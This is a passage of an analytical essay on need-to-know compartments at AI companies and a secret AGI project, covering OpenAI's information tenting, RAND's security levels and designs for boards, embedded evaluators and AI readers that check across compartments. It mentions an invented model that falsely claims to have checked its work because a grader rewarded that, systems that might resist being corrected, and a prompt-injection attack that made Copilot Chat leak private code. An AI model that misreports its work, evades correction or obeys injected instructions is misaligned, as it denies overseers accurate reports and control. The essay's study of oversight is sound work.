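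The agencies have published no study of how many useful connections the restrictions prevented, so the harm from limiting access is unknown. Policy also moved the other way in March 2025, when President Trump ordered agencies to remove barriers to sharing unclassified records with one another and to review whether they were classifying more than they needed to. By 2026 the government still relied on shared networks, with closer monitoring and stricter limits on copying. It had not returned to the separate files of 2001 or the unmonitored database of 2010.

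## Need-to-know rules for AI companies and a secure AGI project

Researchers at AI companies are used to talking freely with colleagues, but since at least 2023 some firms have been building internal compartments. This reverses the direction intelligence agencies took after 2001, when they moved toward sharing more information. The companies' rules are much milder than those a government would probably impose on a single AGI project, but they offer some evidence of how such rules affect AI research.

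### Tents at OpenAI

In July 2025 the Financial Times, citing unnamed people close to OpenAI, reported that the company had adopted "information tenting". Employees can see a project's information only if the company has read them in to that project. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025), the tents kept each team's code, data and conversations separate. One tent covered o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI developed in 2024 under the codename Strawberry. McKay writes in *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* that only people cleared for o1 could discuss it in shared parts of the office.

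OpenAI began tightening security in 2024 and moved faster after January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Distillation requires only access to the finished product, so tents would not have prevented it. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security to prevent rivals from copying* reports that OpenAI described the changes as part of a broader investment in security, not a response to any one incident.

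One person told the Financial Times that under OpenAI's early rules "you either had everything or nothing". Someone who needed a single fact from a project apparently had to join the whole project to get it. The same person said that OpenAI later gave more people access to the things they needed without giving them access to other things. Narrower access makes it easier for people to get facts they know they need, but it doesn't help with facts nobody has thought to ask for.

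SiliconANGLE adds that the tents slowed development and made it harder for teams to work together, but gives no figure for the delay. These three accounts and OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats* all summarise the same Financial Times story, so the coverage is less extensive than it looks.

In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had found a recording device in an executive conference room. According to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), former employees were not surprised, and some staff had raised concerns about security before ChatGPT launched in 2022. Researchers interviewed in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) called for tighter controls on what employees can access. But tents between research teams would have given little protection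 here, because executives are likely to discuss all the teams' work.

That autumn OpenAI also fired three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling confidential information, according to Abdullahi (2026), *OpenAI Fires Safety Researchers as Confidentiality and AI Oversight Collide*. Even if the firings were justified, the researchers' colleagues may now be more cautious about sharing what they know. The 9/11 Commission saw a similar problem among intelligence officers, who could be punished for sharing too much but not for sharing too little.

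### What Anthropic and METR restrict

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023 that his company shared each of what he called its compute multipliers only with people who needed to know about it. Compute multipliers are design improvements that make training more efficient, which has the same effect as adding computing power. Very few employees could therefore leak all of them, though more could leak one.

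Amodei said that if all 1,000 people at a company knew every secret, he could guarantee that it had both a leaker and a spy. This is less of an exaggeration than it sounds. If each person has a 0.46% chance of leaking, the chance that at least one of 1,000 leaks is 99%. At a company of 150, about Anthropic's size at the time, the chance is 50%.

Anthropic shares its safety documents more widely. It removed some passages from the public version of its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, partly to protect intellectual property, but all full-time employees get the complete text. In early 2026 it wrote a report on the risk that one of its models might sabotage the company's work. It gave technical staff the passages cut from the public version of that report, and asked internal and external reviewers whether the cuts were appropriate.

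This division looks sensible, since it protects the multipliers from theft and lets more people check the safety documents. But a safety document contains only what its authors already consider relevant to safety. An employee who can read the whole risk report still can't check a restricted training method for dangers that its authors missed.

Outside evaluators have compartments too. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, gives each unreleased model an animal codename. According to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), only researchers working on a model's evaluation can generate or see its output. These rules limit accidental leaks and the damage from a break-in. They could also prevent anyone at METR from connecting findings about different companies' models, unless the same person worked on both evaluations.

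### Aschenbrenner's case for silos

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, has made the best-known argument for much stricter rules. Fortune (2024) reports that after a hacker broke into OpenAI, Aschenbrenner warned its board in a memo that the company was doing too little to keep foreign governments from stealing its secrets. OpenAI later fired him and said the memo was not the reason.

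In Situational Awareness, a 2024 essay series, Aschenbrenner estimated that thousands of people across the leading companies had access to the most important secrets. He thought only dozens at any one company needed the implementation details of a particular breakthrough, though more would need the general idea. The company could vet those dozens, separate them from other staff and monitor them closely. For a project that had to withstand foreign governments, he called for "rigid information siloing" along with security clearances and secure offices.

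He cites quantitative trading firms as a precedent. People in that business told him they could give away their firm's whole advantage in an hour of conversation, yet these firms keep their secrets.

Aschenbrenner accepts that security would slow research, perhaps by 10%. But he argues that an American lead built at 90% speed is better than one built at full speed and then stolen. A single company might refuse to slow down because its competitors would overtake it, so he wants all of them to accept the same burden. He also expects the government to demand strict security eventually, and thinks that imposing it suddenly would slow research more than preparing gradually.

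The slowdown would reduce the lead by more than 10%, because the lead is the difference between the two projects' progress. Suppose an American project makes 24 months' worth of progress in two years, while a rival that steals nothing makes 12. A 10% slowdown cuts the American project's progress to 21.6 months and its lead from 12 months to 9.6, a 20% reduction. But theft could erase the whole lead, so his conclusion still holds unless the danger of theft is small or silos do little to reduce it.

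His argument is also about safety. A lead of one or two years would give a project time to test a dangerous system properly, whereas a lead of one or two months would force it to rush. Silos could therefore make a project safer even if they hid some errors. Suppose an open project finds 10% of its remaining errors each month and a siloed one finds only 5%. The open project would find 19% of its errors in two months, while the siloed project would find 46% if it had a year.

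This is a strong argument against assuming that openness is always safer, but it applies only to errors that people inside a silo can find given enough time. If an error becomes visible only when someone compares work from two silos, another ten months may not help. A project with a comfortable lead might also use the extra time to build more capable systems instead of testing the ones it has.

Aschenbrenner's estimate of "dozens" may also leave out the people who check the work. A safety researcher might need the details of a technique to explain why a model behaves strangely, just as engineers need them to build with it. If each person has a 0.46% chance of leaking a given secret, there is a 21% chance that at least one of 50 people leaks it. Adding 20 safety researchers raises this to 28%. If the 20 researchers could see every secret, there would be about a 9% chance that at least one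 of them leaked everything.

The comparison with trading firms has a similar weakness. A bad trading strategy soon loses money, so the firm finds out even if few people understand the strategy. But an AI model can pass its tests and sell well for a long time with a dangerous fault that nobody has noticed.

### Why insights are harder to protect than weights

The most detailed plan for compartments at an AI company is in RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which extends RAND's earlier work on protecting model weights. Weights are files, so under the earlier work a company could concentrate on protecting a few places. Even at the second security level in that work, the weights stay on servers and never go onto laptops.

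Algorithmic insights vary much more in how hard they are to steal. Some are large engineering systems that would be hard to copy, but others can be explained in a short conversation. The attention mechanism in the transformer, the design behind modern language models, was extremely valuable and easy to explain. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong connection between how valuable an insight is and how hard it is to steal, so a company can't rely on its best ideas being too complicated to leak.

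A thief who gets a model's weights can use the model immediately. A stolen insight may help the thief improve many generations of models, but only with enough computing power, data and skilled engineers. Insights also lose their value at different rates, since competitors might discover one independently within weeks and take years to find another.

A model's weights can reveal some of the techniques used to make it, so a company that wants to protect its insights must protect its weights too. But restricting access to insights is much more likely to hinder people looking for faults than restricting access to weights is.

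### RAND's five levels

RAND's framework has five security levels for insights, and each one adds to the measures below it. The framework describes what a company would probably have to do to stop a given kind of attacker, but it does not recommend a level.

| Level | Attackers it is meant to stop | Rules between compartments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | None |
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Managers share sensitive work only with teams that need it |
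| 3 | Organised criminals and disloyal employees | Formal compartments with codewords, access lists and separate nondisclosure agreements; software enforces access and records transfers |
| 4 | Leading intelligence agencies in their ordinary operations | Separate encryption keys for each compartment, and few or no shared systems |
| 5 | The most capable states in their highest-priority operations | Physical separation and separate suppliers; staff in a top compartment work in no other |

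The first two levels impose little burden and resemble good practice at ordinary technology companies. Staff would first notice the restrictions at level 3, and levels 4 and 5 would probably change how the whole organisation works. At level 5, people who move between top compartments must first pass a formal review and may have to wait out a cooling-off period. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues admit that this is especially hard for AI researchers, who often need to combine ideas from several areas.

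Level 5 also bans remote work on insights, restricts travel and may require staff to live on site. These rules resemble the outer perimeter at Los Alamos, but without the free discussion that the scientists there received in return. No level above the first matches that bargain. A project with unified access would fail the compartment rules at level 2 even if it met every level 5 rule about buildings and travel. The paper allows companies to reach the same goals by somewhat different means, but treats compartments as the central principle because one well-informed employee can give away an entire insight.

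The rules must cover software as well as people. An internal AI assistant that can search all of a company's code might show employees material from compartments they are not allowed to enter.

### Dr. Chen's question

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the levels with an invented company. Its Training Process team has developed a recipe, a set of techniques and settings that produces a capable model with much less computing power than competitors need. Dr. Chen works on the Data Curation team, which is deciding what training data to prioritise, so she needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the data.

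At a company with no compartments and poor security, a colleague pastes the entire recipe into a channel that dozens of people can read, and Dr. Chen downloads it to her laptop. At level 1, the company's systems are better protected, but she can still read the whole recipe in the other team's files.

At level 2 she can't open those files. She asks her manager, who contacts the head of the Training Process team. The team head decides that she doesn't need the recipe and sends a summary of how its efficiency varies with the data. The arrangement depends on the managers' judgement, since no formal authorisation is required.

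At level 3, the recipe belongs to a compartment called ALPINE, and Dr. Chen's team works in another called SUMMIT. ALPINE's owner has to authorise the exchange. A researcher inside ALPINE then writes a summary that leaves out the techniques and settings. The monitoring system records the transfer and raises an alert because it is the first transfer between the two compartments.

Level 4 requires two people in ALPINE to approve the request. Dr. Chen's copy of the summary carries a unique mark, so investigators could trace it if it leaked. Software also restricts where she can send any document she writes using the summary.

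At level 5 the teams work in separate secure facilities, and Dr. Chen does not know who belongs to ALPINE. She sends her question through administrators who are not cleared for its technical content. Two ALPINE researchers prepare the summary, a security officer reviews it, and two people oversee its physical transfer to her side.

Dr. Chen gets some kind of answer at every level, so the example shows that compartments need not stop all useful exchange. But it does not include an estimate of how long each exchange would take, or consideration of what happens if the summary is wrong or incomplete. From level 2 upwards, Dr. Chen cannot check the summary against the recipe, and whoever writes the summary has to guess what matters to someone choosing data. For example, the summary might give the best proportions of different kinds of data but omit that the order also matters. She could then make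 a poor decision without either team noticing. A follow-up question might reveal the problem, but at the higher levels she would need permission to ask it.

### A safety researcher who does not know what to ask

Dr. Chen's task is also unusually well suited to compartments, because she knows what she needs and that another team has it. Suppose instead that a safety researcher at the same company notices that a new model sometimes claims to have checked its work when it has not. The cause is an automatic grader used in one stage of the training recipe, which gave higher scores to answers that mentioned a check, whether or not the model had done one. The Training Process team knows how the grader works but has not seen the behaviour, and the safety researcher does not know that the grader exists.

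Without compartments, he doesn't have to know in advance where the answer is. He can post examples where the whole company will see them, and someone who built the grader may recognise the pattern. At level 1 he can also search the other teams' files. Either method can fail, because people ignore messages and he may not recognise the important line in a long document.

At level 2 he has to ask his manager for help. The cause could be the data, the recipe, the software that runs the model, or his own test. If the manager describes the behaviour to every team head, one of them may well recognise the cause. So informal need-to-know rules can still work if managers talk to one another and take vague questions seriously.

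Level 3 is much harder. The researcher has to persuade a compartment's owner to release something, but the codewords are chosen to reveal nothing about what each compartment contains. He also can't describe the summary he wants. If he asks ALPINE's staff for anything that might explain the behaviour, they must either reveal a large part of the recipe or guess which part is relevant.

A researcher looking for an unknown cause may also look like a spy. He would request material from many compartments, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues want the monitoring system to flag people who do that, since someone collecting secrets would do the same. A security officer could clear him after a conversation, but other employees might decide that investigating an odd result was not worth the trouble.

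If the cause is in one of ten compartments and he has no clue which, he will need 5.5 requests on average to reach the right one. At a week per request (an invented figure), that takes more than five weeks. Even then, he will find the cause only if someone in that compartment recognises it. Meanwhile, the company may have trained another model with the same grader. If the behaviour comes from a combination of two compartments' work, there are 45 possible pairs, and nobody in either compartment of the right pair could identify the cause from their own compartment's files.

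At level 4, each request to a sensitive compartment would need two approvals. Even if he learned about the grader, restrictions on the ALPINE material would carry over to his own report, so he might need an exemption to warn another team that used a similar grader. At level 5, his question would go to administrators who could not judge which compartment it concerned. He could not ask around, because he would not know who worked where.

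A partial solution would be to send the examples to every compartment and ask each to look for a cause in its own work. The behaviour probably reveals less than the recipe, so this would be safer than letting him read everything. It would work in this case if ALPINE's staff took the time to look and were willing to admit that their grader was at fault. It would help much less with a fault that depends on the work of two compartments.

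This example is invented, and the press accounts of OpenAI's tenting describe delays and frustration, not a safety fault that the tents hid. A long-running failure at Anthropic is poor evidence against need-to-know rules, because it could have happened at a company with no compartments. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, filters meant to stop models from helping with biological weapons did not run on the company's human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to those platforms. A software flag intended for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging.

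The closest real parallel is Oak Ridge, where Segrè found the uranium hazard because he had the freedom to look around, which a safety researcher at level 5 would not have.

### What RAND's experts were asked

RAND's levels rest partly on the judgement of 20 experts. Ten attended a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and the other ten took part remotely. The researchers also held 45-minute interviews with eight experts. They invited mainly security specialists, including four in security engineering, four in security leadership and three in human intelligence. Only one participant had expertise in AI research, and only one in AI safety.

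The participants strongly agreed that protecting insights requires sophisticated compartments. They were a reasonable group to ask how a company could prevent theft, but were poorly placed to judge how the rules would affect research. Their agreement would carry more weight if more of them had worked on finding faults in AI systems.

Participants disagreed about the stricter measures. Some with a background in traditional cybersecurity doubted that advanced physical protections were necessary or worth the money, while most from the intelligence world considered them essential against foreign governments. Measures that would damage productivity, collaboration or company culture were especially controversial. Both sides generally accepted that the threat was real and that strong security had serious drawbacks, but they disagreed about whether the protection justified those drawbacks in particular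 organisations.

The study was not designed to measure one of the most important drawbacks of compartments, the errors they would leave undetected. Experts rated how feasible various kinds of theft were and how well security measures would prevent them, and the researchers compared the two sets of ratings to see where a security level was too weak or too strict. Their analysis of the discussions had a category for the effort and expense of a security measure, but none for mistakes it might hide. This limits what the results can show, but it isn't a fault in the work, because the researchers were studying the loss of secrets.

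Asking more experts about the drawbacks of need-to-know rules might not reveal the errors those rules cause, since experts cannot report an error that nobody has found. A company would have to test for such errors, for instance by hiding a known fault in a model and comparing how often teams with different levels of access find its cause.

A few of RAND's measures might help people find errors. Level 2 protects whistleblowers, though this helps only someone who already knows that something is wrong. Level 4 requires staff to take holidays and rotate duties, so that a replacement might notice something unusual. It also requires independent assessors to test the barriers around each compartment. They look for weak security, not flawed research, but their role shows that even a strict system can admit some outsiders.

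### Strict rules for weights and looser rules for insights

A project can protect some information more strictly than the rest. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest that a company might keep its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2 if it thinks attackers are more likely to go after the weights. Researchers would test models on tightly controlled servers but could discuss training methods fairly easily. The safety researcher would then have a reasonable chance of learning about the grader through his manager.

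The drawback is that level 2 is not meant to stop disloyal employees or foreign intelligence agencies. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival whose methods were two years old could steal the newer ones and get the same results with an eighth of the computing power. Aschenbrenner thinks the secrets on the way to AGI could be worth even more, perhaps as much as having 10 to 100 times the computing power, and that more computing power might not make up for missing some breakthroughs.

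Someone who stole the recipe would still have to train a model, which is beyond most criminal groups but not China. Forethought similarly found that the balance of security risks depends on the attacker. A stolen recipe could also contain an undiscovered fault, such as the one in the grader from the invented example, and the thief might then build that fault into a system that the original project doesn't control.

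A more selective project could restrict only the insights that would be most useful to a thief and least useful to someone looking for faults. A safety researcher needs to know what the grader rewarded, but probably not which settings made training cheaper. This is difficult because someone has to decide what to restrict before anyone knows where the next fault will be.

The division is hardest to make for techniques that companies apply after a model's main training. These techniques often shape how a model behaves, so safety researchers have good reason to study them. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest the techniques may need particular protection, because they are relatively cheap to use and could help even a small group make a publicly available model more dangerous. A project that restricted only its most dangerous insights could still hide the insights that best explain why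 its models misbehave.

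## Proposals for checking a secret AGI project across its compartments

If a project hides some of its training methods from its own safety researchers, someone else has to look for the errors those researchers would miss. For a similar reason, Compton wanted a few people to be exempt from the Manhattan Project's compartments, and after the Iran mission Holloway's group recommended a standing panel of cleared reviewers. The proposals for AI range from better reporting inside a project to letting thousands of outsiders test its models.

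| Design | Who sees across compartments | Who can act on a problem | New leak risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upward reporting | Leaders, auditors and a risk team, largely through reports | A board that can halt training | Reports that gather the project's worst problems in one place |
| Outside evaluators | A few people, as far as the project allows | The project's managers; evaluators can publish | Each evaluator, and the evaluators' own computers |
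| Public safety arguments | Nobody new; outsiders see test scores, safety arguments and the models' behaviour | The same leaders, under outside pressure | Rivals learn what the models can do and may copy their answers |
| AI readers | A model that reads every compartment's files | Whoever receives its warnings | One system that holds every secret |

### Reports to a board that can halt training

Hastings-Woodhouse designed a reporting system for a project run directly by the US government. Technical teams would report on a fixed schedule, such as every quarter, and whenever a model showed a capability on an agreed list. They would also report each time they raised effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) by a set multiple. When she wrote, OpenAI's policy called for tests at every doubling, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold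 increase. A project that scaled up 64-fold would report six times at OpenAI's interval and twice at Google DeepMind's.

The reports would go to a board, selected executive branch officials and two internal teams. The audit team would check whether the project followed its safety rules and whether those rules worked. The risk monitoring team would estimate the probability of catastrophe before each major step, such as starting to train a model or using it inside the project. For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse proposes copying CRITIC, the US government's system for urgent intelligence. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time such intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

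Hastings-Woodhouse would keep the risk monitoring team separate from the people who manage the risks, because anyone who has to decide whether to go ahead may be tempted to adjust the risk estimate. A 1983 National Research Council report, mainly about hazardous chemicals, stopped short of recommending separate staff because the two groups might then talk less. She thinks the stakes justify the separation and proposes weekly meetings to keep the groups talking.

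Staff who disagreed with a decision could use a dissent channel modelled on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's, in which a three-person panel reviews the complaint. Ideally, the panel's members have relevant expertise and are outside the complainant's chain of command. A representative could present the case to keep the complainant anonymous. Any technical employee could also briefly halt a training run, though a saboteur could abuse this power. Extending the halt would require more senior approval.

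The design seems better at making leaders act on bad news than at finding it. The teams would have to present a safety case at each checkpoint, and work would continue only if a supermajority of the board agreed. On the A-12, work continued until someone senior stopped it, and Betti did not stop it after hearing two warnings.

Finding an error that no team recognises is harder. A list of dangerous capabilities includes only those that someone has thought of. In the earlier example of a model that falsely claimed to have checked its work, the cause was an automatic grader, which is not a capability. The team that built the grader would have no reason to mention it in a quarterly report. A dissent channel would not help either, because nobody on that team disagreed with anything.

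Still, the audit and risk monitoring teams would receive reports from every compartment, so two related facts could reach the same reader. Suppose two teams each hold one of these facts, and each has a 20% chance of mentioning a detail it considers unimportant. The reader would then receive both facts 4% of the time. If the report form required teams to list every change in training and every unexplained behaviour, and this raised each team's chance to 80%, the reader would receive both 64% of the time. These figures are invented, but they suggest that the wording of the form matters a great deal. Someone would still have to notice the connection.

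Inspectors general, who audit US government agencies, have the legal power to read an agency's records and subpoena information. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests appointing a special inspector general for the AGI project, with technical experts who would look for ways its safety methods could fail. Such a team could find the grader without waiting for reports.

The board's access to every compartment is less certain. Her plan gives the board the same access to data centres, information and staff as on-site contractors have, but in a compartmented project a contractor may see only one compartment. The law creating the board would therefore have to explicitly grant it access to all of them.

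Upward reporting lets few additional people into the secret, but the reports would be attractive targets for spies. A quarterly summary of what every model can do and where the safeguards are weak could be more useful to a foreign government than most of the files it summarises.

### Outside evaluators at Anthropic

In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. The first team came from METR. Anthropic gave six METR staff company equipment and a workspace in its offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

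Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. The company therefore lets evaluators see the information and has them share "evidence and reasoned conclusions" about the risks. Their role is close to that of a cross-cleared reviewer, except that the evaluators also report to the public.

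In the past, evaluators mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this misses dangers that arise earlier, while a company is using a model internally. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. An evaluator who can only send questions to a finished model cannot check these procedures.

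Employee-level access may not cover everything. Amodei said in 2023 that Anthropic kept its compute multipliers from most of its staff, so an ordinary employee there could not see into every compartment. The METR team does seem to have seen some material of that kind, judging by its first report.

That report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was allowed to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

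A reader therefore learns what METR concluded but cannot check most of the reasoning. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it, so another expert might have read it differently. But a reviewer can do a lot of good without publishing anything, as Segrè did at Oak Ridge, if the people who can fix a problem listen. The assessment measured the speed of research and did not look for faults that lay between teams, so it provides little evidence of how well outsiders would find them.

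Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions. METR, however, cannot make the company act on them. A month before the access began, Gyges (2026) wrote in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was not independent enough, that it had too few staff and that Anthropic could withdraw any authority it had. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of those employees.

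The point about authority is the hardest to answer. A bank's supervisor has legal authority, while Anthropic let METR in voluntarily. The point about staffing is also serious, although METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. By the earlier calculation, six people who could each read only a tenth of what 1,000 employees produce would catch a given conflict less than 2% of the time. But real evaluators would ask questions and follow leads, as Segrè did when he saw the bottle, instead of reading at random. That probably matters more than how many pages they read.

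If each of the six had a 0.46% chance of leaking, the figure used earlier for Anthropic's staff, there would be a 2.7% chance that at least one would leak. Evaluators can also be an easier target than the company they examine. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public AI models, and in the other they probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Giving evaluators the company's equipment should reduce this risk, as long as the secrets stay on it.

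### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, announced agreements with four organisations. Each has a defined subject.

| Assessor | Subject | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months |
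| METR | Misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed | OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives scores |
| Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | Six weeks, with access to a handful of models |
| Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models | Monitoring and debugging training runs | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

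OpenAI gives the assessors some of the resources its researchers use, including source code, training data and conversations with staff, "based on what each evaluation needs". This applies a need-to-know rule to the people who are supposed to check across compartments. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. Transluce also says, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

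A narrow scope is less of a problem when it covers the right material. METR can set its own priorities within the training run and examine the model at different stages, along with its practice attempts and the records of OpenAI's monitors. If the faulty grader had been part of that run, METR might well have seen both the false claims and the scores that encouraged them. But both assessors could miss a fault that involved this run and one of the tests Transluce was examining, unless they could share their findings.

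The assessors also have different rights to publish. Transluce controls the content of its report, but OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information. Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and a company's most capable model may be one of those. The full findings, including those about internal models, will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. As in Hastings-Woodhouse's design, a body above the managers would therefore see findings that are withheld from the public.

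Apollo Research cannot publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule protects OpenAI from misunderstandings and gossip. It could also weaken one of the main advantages of working on site, since Holloway's group thought the questions most in need of answers tended to come up in informal conversation. Apollo can still use such conversations to decide where to look. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits essential.

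Transluce will also report what access it requested and what OpenAI refused. If several assessors did this over several years, outsiders could see which compartments the assessors never entered. OpenAI can screen Transluce's staff for security risks and conflicts of interest before they start. A secret project would insist on similar screening, but screening lets an organisation reject the people assessing it.

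Other companies may make similar arrangements. Anthropic has signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI presents its four agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the accord. The pledge alone does not determine how much the auditors will see. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), which announced a second team of evaluators, notes that there are no standards for what embedded evaluators should have access to or how they should report it, and no settled way to pay for their work. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the evaluations "may not amount to much" if companies restrict access, provide too few resources or give the findings little weight in their decisions.

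It is too early to judge the OpenAI assessments, since Transluce's was due to start only in early December. A secret government project would probably be harder to examine than either company. Its evaluators would need clearances, the government could forbid them to publish even their conclusions, and the project might not have released any models for them to discuss.

### Openness about behaviour and safety, but not weights

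Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, wants far more people to check the work. His April 2025 essay predicted that a few dozen people would have to judge whether the first AGI was trustworthy. He estimated that companies already had new capabilities three to nine months before announcing them. Once AI did much of the research, a project would need fewer people and could stay secret longer. Its leaders would fear public anger, faster competitors and attempts to shut them down.

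He expects the White House to be involved but reluctant to consult many outside experts, because each one might leak. An even smaller group of company leaders and selected officials would then read the reports and decide which warnings to take seriously, and nobody outside would know enough to object.

Kokotajlo thinks this is dangerous because some faults could make a system try to stop people from finding and fixing them. Once a very capable system had wide permissions, one such fault could be catastrophic. He expects several such faults, since nobody can predict a system's goals from how it was trained. He points out that rockets still blow up in tests, even though rocket engineers have well-understood physics and detailed simulations.

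His remedy is to publish a safety case and give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access, while keeping the weights secure. The public could comment on the safety case, and employees could criticise it openly without asking permission. A company would also post its best internal results once its models passed an agreed score.

This plan would also help information cross the project's internal compartments, because people in every compartment could read what was published. Outside researchers could discover that a model falsely claimed to have checked its work, but they could not find the grader that caused it. If they published examples, the people who built the grader could read them, and one of them might recognise the cause. No compartment would have to open its files, and the safety researcher would not have to know whom to ask.

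The most obvious objection is that spies and rivals would read the same material. The AI Futures Project essay replies that the Chinese government will very likely find out what is happening anyway, and that arguments about safety would not help it build AGI faster. Kokotajlo notes that Stalin knew more about the Manhattan Project than Congress did. The comparison is fair, since Fuchs and Hall got past very strict security, but the Soviet Union was unusually good at spying. A commenter on the essay pointed out that American AI companies probably don't spy on one another nearly as well, and thought the disclosures could show competitors which line of research to follow, help them raise money and let them train their own models on the answers.

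Monitoring could reduce the copying. Another commenter suggested that people, with help from AI, check about 0.1% of the outside researchers' conversations. If ten thousand researchers each had 20 conversations a day, a small team could manage the 200 daily checks. But monitoring cannot keep what the researchers learn secret. If each had a 0.1% chance of leaking, the project should expect about ten leakers. It could therefore share with them only what it was prepared to see published.

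Kokotajlo once thought that announcing progress would make rivals race harder. He no longer does, because he expects them to race about as hard as they can whatever they are told. He offers little evidence for this, and it may not be true of governments that have yet to take AGI seriously. The American bomb project sped up in 1941 partly because British scientists had concluded that a bomb was possible. A published score showing that AGI was close could speed up rival projects in the same way.

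He claims less about power. He accepts that the same tiny group would make the decisions, but thinks it would hear a wider range of views and find it harder to seize power with AGI if the public knew what it had. One commenter doubted that this would change much, because whoever chose the system's goals would still hold the power. Kokotajlo's ten thousand researchers would know a lot about the project but have no say in its decisions, so they would depend on public pressure, the courts or Congress. Hastings-Woodhouse's board could stop the project, but few outsiders could tell whether it should.

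Kokotajlo says he is less sure of his recommendations than of the problem. A government would also find them hard to accept, because officials might regard AGI's existence and capabilities as the secret most worth keeping.

### AI systems that read every compartment

Human reviewers cannot read everything that a large project produces, but an AI system might be able to. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes letting the risk monitoring team use the project's models to help forecast risks, with the board's approval. A more ambitious version would give a model the files of every compartment and have it send a warning when two files conflicted. Employees could not ask it questions or see what it had read.

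The last restriction matters because an assistant that answers employees' questions can reveal material from compartments closed to them, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn. Outsiders can also exploit such tools. In 2025 researchers showed that hidden instructions could make GitHub's Copilot Chat, an AI assistant for programmers, reveal source code and passwords from private files. A reader that answered no questions would be much harder to exploit in this way.

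The project could also limit what the warnings contained. Ten compartments form 45 pairs, so a weekly message that could only name one pair, or report that there was nothing to compare, would carry about 5.5 bits of information. A year of messages would carry 287 bits, roughly as much as 36 typed characters. A spy who controlled the reader might leak a short hint this way, but not a training recipe.

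Such a message would not tell anyone what the conflict was. A cross-cleared person would have to look at the two files and decide what to do, so the reader would direct human reviewers but could not replace them. It could still help a lot. A reader that went through everything and noticed 30% of conflicts would catch more than 15 times as many as six people who could each read only a tenth of the material. Running five copies would add little, because they would tend to miss the same conflicts.

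False alarms could reduce this advantage considerably. Ten thousand documents make about 50 million pairs. If the reader wrongly flagged one pair in a million, the reviewers would get 50 false warnings. If it also found three of the ten real conflicts in the files, about one warning in 18 would be genuine. Reviewers could easily check 53 warnings. But a reader that was wrong ten times as often would send them more than 500, and they might soon stop taking the warnings seriously.

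Storing the files is a bigger security problem. A reader would need the encryption keys to every compartment, which would undo the separation that RAND's fourth level requires. At the fifth level, where the top compartments share no network, someone would have to carry copies of the most sensitive files to a single machine. The project could instead put a separate reader in each compartment and let the readers exchange short summaries, but each would have to guess which details mattered to the others, as Dr. Chen's colleagues did.

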